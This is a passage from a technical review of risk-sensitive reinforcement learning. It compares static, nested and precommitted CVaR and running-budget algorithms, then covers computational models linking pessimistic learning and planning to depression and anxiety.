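CVaR_α[R₀ + γ CVaR_α[R₁ + γ CVaR_α[R₂ + …]]]

The nested agent expects to take the sure 0 at B and does so. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that repeat a one-step measure in this way. That proof concerns whether successive scores agree. The precommitted agent's choices are also consistent, but only because it tracks its changing α.

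### How nesting compounds caution

The nested form can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their tree so that either action at B also has a 10% chance of leading to a state D. From D, the agent has a 10% chance of reaching a state E and otherwise gets 0. From E, it has a 10% chance of getting −5 and otherwise gets 0. Getting −5 from A takes four steps, each with a probability of 10%, so the chance is 1 in 10,000.

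At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes from E is the −5, so E scores −5. At D, the worst tenth is the chance of reaching E, so D also scores −5. The same happens at B and then at A, so going right scores −5. Going left scores −4, so the agent takes the sure loss of 4. Going right and choosing the safe action at B would have returned about 1.8 on average. The −5 barely affects the fixed and precommitted forms, which score that same plan at −0.005 from A.

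Static and nested CVaR differ in how much the imaginary opponent can change the probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that static CVaR equals the average result against an opponent who can change the probabilities at every step, provided that the changes along any path multiply to no more than 1/α. At α = 0.1, this opponent could make the −5 at most ten times as likely. Under nested CVaR, the opponent can multiply a probability by up to ten at each of the four steps, which is enough to turn a 1 in 10,000 chance into a certainty.

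Nesting can even reverse the effect of adding good opportunities. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), a companion paper, Gagne and Dayan consider a series of stages that each pay 1 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability. At α = 0.1 the scores are:

| Number of stages | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −3 |
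| 4 | 0.88 | −4 |

Several losses in a row are unlikely, so the static score improves as stages are added. The nested score gets worse, because it is calculated as if every stage will go badly. It therefore depends on how finely the designer divides a task into steps, which makes α hard to interpret.

Nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a reward of 1 lies two steps ahead, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode first. At α = 0.1, nesting treats each 5% chance as 50% and scores the reward at 0.25. The overall chance of losing the reward is 9.75%, which makes up nearly all of the worst tenth of outcomes, so static CVaR scores it at only 0.025. Gagne and Dayan show that in this kind of problem the nested agent behaves like an ordinary agent with a lower discount factor. In this example, the discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.5 per step, so an observer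 could easily mistake the agent's caution for impatience.

### Three agents above a lava pit

To show the differences in behaviour, Gagne and Dayan simulated a grid with three rows above a lava pit. The agent starts at the top left. It receives a reward of 3 for reaching the goal by leaving on the right, −2 for quitting by leaving on the left, and −15 for falling into the lava. It has an 8% chance of slipping down a row when it moves right and a 4% chance when it moves left.

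At α = 0.18, the three forms produced different policies. The precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square, even those in the bottom row, just above the lava. The fixed agent set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped to a lower row. The nested agent quit at the start and took the −2. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behaved alike, either all pursuing the goal or all quitting.

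If the precommitted agent started at the top, it has already accounted for the bad luck of reaching the bottom row, so turning back there would lower its score as judged from the start. Continuing looks reckless because the agent would quit if it started in the bottom row with α = 0.18. Whether it should continue depends on whether the designer cares about the whole journey or about the danger the agent now faces.

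The companion paper uses another grid, with lava along the bottom and the goal on the far side. There, the nested agent goes straight to the top before crossing. The precommitted agent takes more risk early on and then keeps further from the lava, because each step it survives lowers its α. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted "house money" effect, since gamblers who are ahead often become bolder.

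These simulations of ideal agents don't show which form animals or people use. Gagne and Dayan also fitted CVaR to human choices in a two-step task, but the task was too simple to distinguish the three forms.

### Why static CVaR needs a running budget

Temporal-difference learning uses the Bellman equation, a step-by-step calculation that works for means because an average of averages is still the overall average.

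Static CVaR doesn't decompose in the same way. In the first tree, B's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, but the agent at A needs B's mean under the gamble, which is 0.7. The best action can also depend on what has already happened. A gamble may be acceptable for an agent that has collected a large reward but too dangerous for an agent in the same state with nothing.

In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott solved this by adding one number to the state. Their method uses another formula for CVaR:

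CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(0, b − Z)] }

Here b is a target return, and max(0, b − Z) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the target. For a fixed b, minimising the average shortfall is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the agent tracks how much of the target is left. This amount starts at b and falls by each reward the agent receives. With discounting, the agent also divides the remainder by γ at each step. The agent then compares different values of b and keeps the best.

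In Gagne and Dayan's first tree, the gamble is the better choice at B when the budget is 1. It falls 3 short of the budget with 10% probability, an average shortfall of 0.3, while the sure 0 always falls 1 short. Because the agent reaches B only 10% of the time, its average shortfall from A is 0.03, and the score is 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. With a budget of 0, the sure 0 has no shortfall and is the better choice, but the score is 0. The agent therefore starts with a budget of 1 and takes the gamble if it reaches B.

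Adding information to the state also works for other objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) maximises VaR by adding the remaining goal to the state, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) handles a range of static risk measures by adding the total cost so far.

But the budget is continuous, so tracking it gives even a small problem infinitely many states. Researchers therefore looked for a more convenient number to track.

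### A popular method that overstates safety

Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current α instead of a budget. Since α lies between 0 and 1, a program can store values for a modest number of levels of α and interpolate between them. They tested the method on a grid with thousands of states and claimed that a single run would find the best policy for every starting α. Many later algorithms built on it, including one for planning how automated vehicles move.

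Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail however finely it divides α. In their counterexample, α = 0.5 and the agent begins in one of two states with equal probability. One state always gives a reward of 10. In the other, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%.

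If the agent takes the sure 0, its overall outcomes are 0 and 10 with equal probability, and the mean of the worst half is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 (20% of all outcomes) and 10 (30%), with a mean of −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but Chow and colleagues' method gives 4.

The error lies in the order of moves. In CVaR, the agent chooses a policy first, and the opponent then changes the probabilities as harmfully as it can. The method lets the opponent change the probability of each starting state first and then lets the agent choose its action in response, which no real agent can do. The opponent wants to make the state with the choice very likely, but the more likely that state is, the closer the agent's α there gets to 1 and the more attractive the gamble becomes. The opponent therefore stops at a probability of 60%, where both actions give an overall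 score of 4.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the problem to policies that change their action with the running α. The calculation can overestimate the true CVaR of such a policy but never underestimate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The calculation is exact for a policy that ignores the running α, which may explain why the flaw went unnoticed for years.

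Godbout and Durand also proved that no algorithm can always find a single policy that uses only the state and the running α and is optimal for every starting level. In a three-action version of the counterexample, the best action differs for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the best plans for all three levels lead to the same state with the same running α of 0.5. A policy that uses only the state and the running α can't choose a different action for each level.

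Gagne and Dayan used the method of Chow and colleagues to compute the precommitted policy for their grid, so the flaw could have affected it. A direct check shows that the policy is nevertheless optimal at α = 0.18. The agent needs three slips to reach the lava, and none of the simulated episodes lasted more than ten moves. An agent that always heads right therefore falls in at most about 4% of the time. All its falls fit inside the worst 18%, so its CVaR is

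3 − (3 − mean)/0.18

which is about −1 at worst. Any policy that misses the goal more than 18% of the time scores −2 or less, because its worst 18% contains nothing better than quitting. For any policy that misses less often, the same formula applies, and the highest mean gives the highest CVaR. Heading right from every square gives the highest mean in this grid, as the agents' behaviour at high α shows, so no policy can beat it.

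The results for the two trees are also reliable, because they come from direct arithmetic. The companion paper's result on the grid is less certain, because the precommitted agent's route there varies with its running α, which is when the method can go wrong.

### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has largely returned to the running budget, which the counterexample doesn't affect. Muni and colleagues tackle a practical weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's version, in which the agent gets no feedback until the end, when it finds out how far it missed the target. In long tasks this makes it hard to tell which actions helped. Their algorithm instead rewards the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

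step reward = max(0, b) − max(0, b − r)

When the agent is 5 short of the target, a reward of 2 cuts the shortfall to 3 and counts in full. When it is 1 short, a reward of 4 counts as only 1, because anything beyond the target is ignored. If the discounting is handled correctly, these adjusted step rewards add up to the same objective, so the best policy doesn't change.

The change also makes the calculation converge to the right answer on the usual space of bounded value functions, where the older calculation settles on a value of zero everywhere. Muni and colleagues divide the budget into a grid and prove limits on the resulting error. A single run covers every starting budget, and therefore every α. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result of Godbout and Durand, because the policy depends on the remaining budget instead of the running α.

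Muni and colleagues also review some alternatives. One algorithm from 2026 learns a tail value and a tail probability, but works only for tasks of fixed length. Two others, from 2025 and 2026, combine the budget with distributional learning. An agent can't get the same result just by learning distributions and applying CVaR at each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that sampling quantiles unevenly yields policies that maximise the chosen distortion measure, which is true for a single decision. For several decisions, Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that such methods can learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

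Other researchers have studied how much experience a budget-based agent needs. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) proves a near-optimal limit on the total CVaR the agent loses while it learns, but assumes it can solve its planning problem exactly before each episode. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the budget to agents that must infer rewards from unreliable human judgements. It proves that once the budget is part of the state, the agent gains nothing by randomising its actions.

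Nested CVaR is attractive for planning because it needs no budget. Trinh and colleagues use it in tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state. Their programs store a distribution for each action but pass only a CVaR-based score back to the previous step. The error in the estimated score shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a hundred times as many simulations should cut the error about tenfold. But the estimate converges to the nested score, so with enough simulations the planner would still take the sure −4 in Gagne and Dayan's extended tree.

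## Depressed mood as a shift towards the pessimistic end

An engineer can make an agent cautious by having it average only the lowest of its learned quantiles. A brain might become cautious in a similar way if its optimistic predictors stopped working. In *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025), Matthew Botvinick and three colleagues propose that this happens in major depression, whose main symptoms are persistent low mood and anhedonia, a loss of pleasure in ordinary things. They report no new experiments. Their theory joins two older lines of research on depression by assuming that dopamine neurons store a distribution of future reward.

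### Silent neurons and unequal learning

The theory starts from the effect of stress on dopamine neurons. In healthy rodents, another brain region, the ventral pallidum, inhibits many dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area and keeps them silent. Grace and colleagues found that chronic mild stress, a standard way of producing depression-like behaviour in rodents, silences many more of these neurons, while those that stay active fire much as before. Other researchers prevented such behaviour in stressed animals by stimulating the neurons with light, and produced it in unstressed animals by silencing them. Some other animal models of depression have given conflicting results.

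The human evidence for this premise is indirect. About 35% of people with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, have depression. In late-life depression, symptoms tend to be worse in people with fewer dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. But those neurons have died, whereas the silencing that Grace and colleagues describe is reversible.

In the other line of research, on learning, Botvinick and colleagues cite many studies in which depressed people learned less from good outcomes but learned normally, or even more than usual, from bad ones. This pattern would be unexpected if all dopamine neurons signaled the same prediction error, because silencing some of them should then weaken both the bursts after good surprises and the dips after bad ones, so depressed people should learn less from both. Bennett and Niv had suggested that the two-rate rule could capture the observed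 pattern if depression lowers α⁺ and leaves α⁻ unchanged or raises it.

Suppose the learning rates α⁺ and α⁻ both start at 0.2, and α⁺ then halves to 0.1. The asymmetry τ falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and so does the value of an even gamble between 0 and 1. A sure 0.5 keeps its value, so the person becomes averse to risk.

The main alternative is that depression makes people less sensitive to reward. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate the two possibilities using 392 experimental sessions. Their approach includes a reward sensitivity ρ, which multiplies every reward. With ρ = 0.67, the even gamble again falls to about 0.33, but the sure 0.5 falls to 0.33 too, so the person expects less reward without becoming more averse to risk. According to *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*,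 the analysis linked anhedonic depression to lower reward sensitivity. Botvinick and colleagues favour unequal learning, partly because researchers have found little evidence that depression reduces the immediate pleasure of a reward. For example, depressed people rate sugar water about as pleasant as other people do.

### Losing the optimistic predictors

Botvinick and colleagues connect the two lines of research by supposing that stress mainly silences the optimistic dopamine neurons. For example, five predictors with τ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 settle at those same values on the even gamble, for an average of 0.5. If the top two fall silent, the other three keep their predictions and the average drops to 0.3.

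The same loss changes how the population responds to surprises. Suppose each neuron multiplies positive errors by τ and negative errors by 1 − τ, and starts with a prediction of 0 for a fair bet that wins or loses 1.

| Active predictors | Average value of the even gamble | Average value of the fair bet after learning | Total signal from a first win | Total signal from a first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
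| All five | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Lowest three | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −2.1 |

The signal from a win shrinks by 64%, but the signal from a loss by only 16%. Silencing neurons can therefore weaken learning from good outcomes with little effect on learning from bad ones. A theory in which all dopamine neurons are identical can't explain this difference.

Botvinick and colleagues simulated a "healthy" model with a full range of predictors and a "depressed" one without the most optimistic predictors. On a fair one-dollar bet, the depressed model settled on a lower value than the healthy one, and its total prediction-error signal was smaller, especially after wins. It learned faster when choosing between losing a dollar and getting nothing than when choosing between winning a dollar and getting nothing. It also came to prefer a sure 50 cents to an even chance of a dollar or nothing.

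These simulations show that losing the optimistic predictors would be enough to produce several features of depression, but other changes would be enough too. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences could be much the same if individual neurons stayed active but changed how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. The theory also requires the brain to average whichever neurons are still active without correcting for the missing ones. An agent that scored the gamble with its τ = 0.5 predictor alone would still value it at 0.5, because that predictor survives.

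The theory depends on the loss being selective. If stress silenced dopamine neurons at random, a large population would keep roughly the same average and the pessimism would disappear. Botvinick and colleagues call this selectivity the "most speculative component" of the theory, and it remains untested. They argue that it is plausible because optimistic and pessimistic striatal neurons differ biologically, and because Parkinson's disease also affects some groups of dopamine neurons more than others.

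Botvinick and colleagues suggest testing the theory directly by recording dopamine neurons in chronically stressed rodents and measuring each neuron's asymmetry, as Dabney and colleagues did in healthy mice. If the theory is right, neurons with high τ should be under-represented. Botvinick and colleagues also predict that long-term inhibition of D1 striatal neurons, but not D2 neurons, will lead to depression-like behaviour.

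### A lower baseline instead of missing neurons

In *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, Romero Pinto and Uchida (2025) explain pessimistic learning without assuming a change in the mix of dopamine neurons. Brief bursts and dips in dopamine carry prediction errors, while the background level in the striatum, called tonic dopamine, changes slowly. In their model, this background level sets how much the striatum learns from each burst and each dip.

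Striatal neurons detect dopamine through receptors. If C is the dopamine concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors of a given type, the occupied share is roughly

C / (C + K)

In their 2023 preprint, Romero Pinto and Uchida put K, the concentration at which dopamine occupies half the receptors, at about 1,000 nanomolar for D1 receptors and 10 nanomolar for D2 receptors. They put the normal dopamine level at 50 to 100 nanomolar. At 100 nanomolar, dopamine occupies about 9% of D1 receptors and 91% of D2 receptors. A burst can fill many empty D1 receptors but few D2 receptors, because most D2 receptors are already full. A dip empties many D2 receptors but has little effect on D1. In the model, D1 neurons therefore learn from positive errors and D2 neurons from negative ones, and the value of an option is the D1 total minus the D2 total.

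Changing the baseline upsets this balance. The table shows how much occupancy changes when a burst triples the dopamine level and when a dip cuts it to a third. If the two learning rates are proportional to these changes, the changes also determine τ.

| Baseline dopamine | Rise in D1 occupancy after a burst | Fall in D2 occupancy after a dip | τ, and value of the even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nanomolar | 8 points | 21 points | 0.28 |
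| 100 nanomolar | 14 points | 14 points | 0.50 |
| 200 nanomolar | 21 points | 8 points | 0.72 |

Less background dopamine makes the agent pessimistic and more makes it optimistic, even though the bursts and dips are the same size relative to the baseline in every row. The exact figures are tentative, because the range that Romero Pinto and Uchida treat as normal includes both of the first two rows. Researchers also dispute whether D1 and D2 receptors differ this much at the molecular level. The general pattern has better support, because experiments in behaving animals found that rises in dopamine mainly trigger signalling inside D1 neurons and falls mainly trigger it inside D2 neurons.

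The silencing of dopamine neurons that Grace and colleagues found in stressed rodents could fit this account as well as it fits the theory of Botvinick and colleagues. If half the dopamine neurons fell silent, even at random, and the baseline halved as a result, from 100 to 50 nanomolar, the value of the even gamble would drop from 0.50 to 0.28.

### Mice that became optimistic

Romero Pinto and Uchida tested the two mechanisms on recordings that Tian and Uchida published in 2015. Tian and Uchida had destroyed the habenula, a small brain structure implicated in depression, in five mice and performed a sham operation on seven others. They then recorded the mice's dopamine neurons while the mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water.

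The lesioned mice licked more in anticipation of uncertain rewards. The increase built up over several sessions, as expected if the mice were learning new values. Romero Pinto and Uchida could explain the increase with unequal learning rates but not with a change in reward sensitivity. The dopamine neurons' responses to the odours also became more optimistic. In the control mice, the average response to the 50% odour was about halfway between the responses to the other two. In the lesioned mice, it was significantly above halfway, as the two-rate rule predicts when τ is above 0.5.

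If a changed mix of neurons had caused this optimism, the average asymmetry of their responses to rewards and omissions should have risen. Romero Pinto and Uchida measured each neuron's asymmetry and found that it varied widely in both groups, and more so in the lesioned mice, but the mean was the same. They also simulated a population with a raised mean. Its values became optimistic, but its responses to the odours didn't match the recordings.

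The dopamine neurons had a higher baseline firing rate in the lesioned mice. Romero Pinto and Uchida put the measured firing rates into a standard model of how neurons release and reabsorb dopamine, and calculated the resulting occupancy of D1 and D2 receptors. The learning rates predicted from this occupancy favoured good surprises over bad ones, and a simulated learner with those rates reproduced the optimistic responses to the odours. The simulation also reproduced the lesioned mice's smaller overall dopamine responses to the odours. These responses are smaller because a mouse that already expects more before an odour arrives is less surprised by it.

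For these mice, the baseline explanation is clearly better than a changed mix of neurons. But the evidence comes from only twelve animals, and Romero Pinto and Uchida calculated the dopamine level in the striatum instead of measuring it. The lesion also made the mice optimistic, and stress might produce pessimism through a different mechanism. The same recordings showed the link between asymmetry and reversal point that Dabney and colleagues had reported, so a distributional code and a shifting baseline could easily coexist. The recordings that Botvinick and colleagues want from stressed rodents would also help test the baseline explanation, which predicts slower background activity with no shortage of optimistic neurons.

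Romero Pinto and Uchida also reinterpret two human studies. Cools and colleagues (2009) used brain scans to estimate healthy volunteers' capacity to produce dopamine. Those with a higher capacity learned better from gains, relative to losses. Timmer and colleagues (2018) gave a gambling task to people with Parkinson's disease. Off medication, those with a history of depression tended to be more averse to losses, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Dopamine medication reduced this aversion most in the people with the most severe depression. Both results are in the direction the model predicts, but production capacity is only a rough guide to the baseline dopamine level, and loss aversion corresponds to τ only under extra assumptions.

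### Expectations, surprises and mood

Both theories explain low values more directly than they explain low mood. Botvinick and colleagues bridge the gap with a model of happiness that Rutledge and colleagues had developed from gambling experiments. After every two or three choices, people rated how happy they felt at that moment. The model predicts each rating from three kinds of recent event:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ · (sure rewards) + w₂ · (expected values) + w₃ · (prediction errors)

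Each bracket is a sum over past choices in which older choices count for less. If the weight halves with each choice, a surprise from two choices ago counts a quarter as much as the latest. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline mood. Because w₂ is positive, people feel better after choosing a gamble with a higher average payoff. Botvinick and colleagues infer from this that people who have learned pessimistic values should feel worse.

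Low expectations also make pleasant surprises more common, which complicates this account. Suppose w₂ is 1 and w₃ is 2. An unbiased person values the even gamble at 0.5 and has an average prediction error of 0, so the gamble adds 0.5 to happiness on average. A pessimist who values it at 0.3 has an average error of 0.2, so it adds 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. Pessimism lowers average mood in this model only if expectations matter more than surprises, and in later gambling experiments with 1,142 people, surprises mattered more. The problem goes away if mood depends on errors after the brain has scaled them unequally. For a settled predictor with τ = 0.3, a win gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and a loss gives −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21, so the errors cancel on average and only the low expectation affects average mood.

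Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested the happiness model in depression. In the laboratory, 54 depressed people and 20 controls chose between sure amounts and gambles whose odds they didn't have to learn. Expectations and prediction errors affected happiness about equally in the two groups, and the depressed group didn't take significantly fewer risks. The clearest difference was in baseline mood, which was lower in people with more severe symptoms (correlations of about −0.5). In a smartphone version with 1,833 people, those with more severe symptoms also had a lower baseline mood (−0.30), and prediction errors affected their mood slightly more.

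A lower baseline could reflect pessimistic values that people learned outside the experiment, but w₀ is the part of mood that the events of the game don't explain, so it could be lower for many other reasons.

Rutledge and colleagues also scanned 32 of the depressed participants and the 20 controls during another task, which required no learning. Prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, were no weaker in the depressed group. This does not fit well with the theory that optimistic neurons have fallen silent. In the five-predictor example, once the predictors have settled on the even gamble, losing the two most optimistic shrinks the total signal from 0.85 to 0.55 after a win, and by the same amount after a loss. Some of that shrinkage should be visible even in a task that requires no learning.

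Studies of learning have found weaker prediction error signals. Kumar, Goer and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired reward prediction error encoding and striatal-midbrain connectivity in depression*, reported weaker signals in 25 unmedicated patients than in 26 controls. *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression* (2025) reports them in both the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens in patients with unipolar depression. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that in moderate depression the brain may compute prediction errors normally but use them differently. That fits the baseline account fairly well, because a change in background dopamine can alter learning without changing the bursts and dips. But brain scans measure blood flow, which reflects much more than dopamine, and none of these studies could distinguish optimistic neurons from pessimistic ones.

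Some of the conflicting results on mood could come from mixing depression with anxiety, since the two often occur together. The later gambling experiments were part of a project with 2,043 people that used questionnaires to separate symptoms specific to depression, those specific to anxiety, and those common to both. Mood responded less to prediction errors in people with more depression-specific symptoms and more in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms, although the anxiety pattern didn't appear among 116 patients with mood and anxiety disorders. If both effects are real, they could cancel out in studies that measure depression with a single score. But the correlations were weak (about −0.22 between depression-specific symptoms and the effect of prediction errors in the patients).

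The shared symptoms predicted both caution and a low baseline mood, while neither set of specific symptoms consistently predicted either. A theory that explains risk aversion by something particular to depression may therefore have the wrong cause.

The happiness model may also need to separate surprises that help people learn from those that don't. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness depended on surprises about whether a reward came, which helped people learn its probability, but not on surprises about its size, which were irrelevant to learning. If mood mainly reflects how learning is going, a low learned value may not be enough to cause a low mood.

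### Do depressed people learn differently?

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) is the largest test of unequal learning, covering 27 articles and 3,085 people, 1,242 of them patients. A conventional meta-analysis found no significant difference between patients and controls in learning rates for reward or punishment, but only 14 of the articles had estimated the two rates separately.

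Pike and Robinson therefore took the model that each article had fitted to its participants and used it to simulate those participants' choices in five standard tasks. They then fitted one common set of models to all the simulated choices. In this analysis, patients' learning rates were 0.107 standard deviations higher for punishment and only 0.021 lower for reward.

This supports a pessimistic asymmetry, but the difference is tiny. If the rates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen patient would have a higher punishment rate than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time. The reported margin of error, about 0.001, is misleadingly small because it reflects millions of simulated choices instead of the number of people. The method also assumes that a person's learning rate carries over from one task to another, which Pike and Robinson themselves doubt.

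The pattern also differs from the weak learning about good outcomes that Botvinick and colleagues set out to explain, since Pike and Robinson mostly found strong learning about bad outcomes. Anxiety may account for some of the difference, because *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* points out that the meta-analysis pooled anxious and depressed patients. In *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* (2025), the main difference between diagnoses was a higher punishment learning rate in people with a history of anxiety.

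Pike and Robinson found no reliable difference in reward sensitivity, in contrast to the earlier analysis by Huys and colleagues. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) reports that people with anhedonic traits learned normally in a game where they had to keep track of three options with changing rewards. It also cites a meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues that found larger deficits in depression, of about 0.35 standard deviations in reinforcement learning and 0.64 in the tendency to favour the more rewarded response. These are measures of performance, which can suffer for many reasons besides a low learning rate. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry doesn't appear in every experiment, and cite work by Chung and colleagues (2017) in which depressed people valued options normally when they had nothing to learn.

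Even a real difference in performance may have little to do with learning rates. In *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 54 healthy people and 32 patients, 20 with major depression and 12 with generalised anxiety disorder. On each trial, participants chose between two shapes, each with an amount attached, and only one shape would deliver its amount. In some blocks the same shape was more likely to do so throughout, while in others the odds switched every 20 trials. The amounts were points in one half of the experiment and electric shocks in the other.

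Suppose one shape has a 75% chance of giving 20 points and the other has a 25% chance of giving 50. The first gives 15 points on average and the second 12.5. Someone who looks only at the amounts will choose the second, even if they have learned the odds well. A researcher who assumes that everyone considers both odds and amounts could mistake this for slow learning.

Fang and colleagues fitted a model in which people mix three strategies:

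| Strategy | Weight in healthy people | Weight in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds by the amount | 50% | 37% |
| Look only at the amount | 14% | 36% |
| Repeat earlier choices | 36% | 27% |

When the model included these strategies, the learning rates of patients and healthy people no longer differed significantly (p = 0.49). The model also fitted the choices better than models that explained the differences by learning rates. The patients' choices seemed to level off short of the true odds instead of catching up later, and the model reproduced this pattern, which slow learning alone has trouble explaining.

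The patient group was small and mixed two diagnoses. More importantly, the result came from the simplest version of the model, which uses a single rate for learning the odds from good and bad outcomes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against slow learning in patients than against different learning rates for the two kinds of outcome.

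## Anxiety and avoidance as pessimistic planning

Most studies of learning rates use single choices, but people with anxiety disorders often avoid situations that are many steps away from any danger. Someone who fears humiliation at a party may turn down the invitation weeks ahead, even though they could go and leave early. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, point out that such early avoidance is puzzling in someone who plans ahead, because a danger they can reliably avoid later should pose little threat now. They propose that anxious people don't trust themselves to make the right choice later.

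### Doubting one's own later choices

An ordinary planner scores an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action available afterwards. Zorowitz and colleagues replace that best action with a mixture of the best and the worst:

Q = r + γ · [w · (best next Q) + (1 − w) · (worst next Q)]

Q is the score of an action, r is its immediate reward, and w is the agent's confidence that it will choose well next time. If the action can lead to several states, the agent averages the bracketed term over them. An agent with w = 1 is an ordinary planner, and one with w = 0 expects to make the worst possible choice at every later step.

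Suppose three rooms in a row lead to a loss of 10. In each room the agent can leave safely, which is worth 0, or go one room further. With w = 0.6 and no discounting, the last room is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4. In the middle room, the worst choice is to go on to the last room, so the middle room is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6. By the same calculation, the first room is worth −0.64.

The true value of every room is 0, because the agent can always leave. If entering the first room gave a reward of 0.5, an ordinary planner would enter, collect the reward and leave. The anxious agent scores entering at 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14 and stays out. The threat is three bad decisions away, and the agent would make none of them, because in the model it always takes the action with the highest score. Only its forecast of its later choices is wrong. The same scores would be accurate for an agent that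 actually made the worst choice 40% of the time.

This kind of pessimism does not require a distribution of outcomes. The agent stores one number per action, and nothing in the three rooms depends on chance. An agent that used CVaR and counted on using the exits would score every room at 0, whatever its α, because the return from leaving does not vary.

The agent could also doubt the world instead of itself. An agent that expects exits to jam 40% of the time would get the same scores as one that expects to walk past them just as often. Zorowitz and colleagues add a third version, in which the agent doesn't know what state it is in and assumes a bad one. All three produce similar avoidance, but a therapist would have to change a different belief in each case.

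### What the model explains

In the balloon analogue risk task, a standard laboratory test of risk-taking, each pump of a virtual balloon earns a little money but raises the chance that the balloon will burst and wipe out the earnings. The player can cash out at any time. Two studies found that more anxious people pump less. Suppose a player has earned 4, the next pump is safe and adds 1, and the pump after that is certain to burst the balloon. An ordinary planner pumps once more and cashes out with 5. A player with w = 0.6 gives a weight of 0.4 to pumping again by mistake and losing the 5, so they score the safe pump at 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1 and cash out with 4.

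If this explanation is right, anxiety should matter only when the danger leaves time for later choices. Fung and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a game where players gathered points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious players fled earlier from slow predators, which gave them several more chances to escape, but not from fast ones, which attacked immediately.

The model could also explain why people often reject a sequence of moves that starts with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. Some studies found this more often in people with more symptoms of anxiety or depression. The usual explanation is pruning, in which people stop thinking about a path once they see the loss. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a choice between winning 140 and losing 20. An ordinary planner scores the path at 70. An agent with w = 0.5 considers the whole path but scores it at −10, because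 it expects to pick the wrong move half the time. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by changing only what follows the loss. Someone who prunes shouldn't respond to the change, but someone who doubts their later choices should take the path more often as the later outcomes improve.

Learning under this bias could also lead from anxiety to depression. In a simulated grid with one reward and one danger, negative values spread from the danger until the agent stopped expecting any reward and stopped moving. Correcting the agent's belief about its later choices might not change its behavior quickly, because it would still have to relearn all the values it had stored under the old belief. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why anxiety often returns after treatment.

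These results come from simulations. Zorowitz and colleagues did not fit the model to anxious people's choices, but they do make one testable prediction. Healthy people tend to prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that doesn't, even when both give the same average reward. Anxious people should have a weaker preference, or even the opposite one, because they expect to misuse the further choice.

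### Avoidance and worry under a low α

Gagne and Dayan (2022), in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, explain avoidance by the agent's preferences instead of its beliefs. Avoidance can be the optimal policy for an agent with a very low α, even if it knows the odds and expects to choose well. They treat worry as a form of offline planning, in which the agent simulates possible futures while it isn't acting.

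The trap, with its 5% chance of −9, shows why such an agent would think so much about disasters. Suppose planning could reduce the loss from 9 to 5. The mean would rise by only 0.2, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 would rise by 2, from −4 to −2. The cautious agent therefore gains ten times as much from planning for the disaster as an agent that maximizes the mean, and it gains nothing from planning how to improve the good outcomes.

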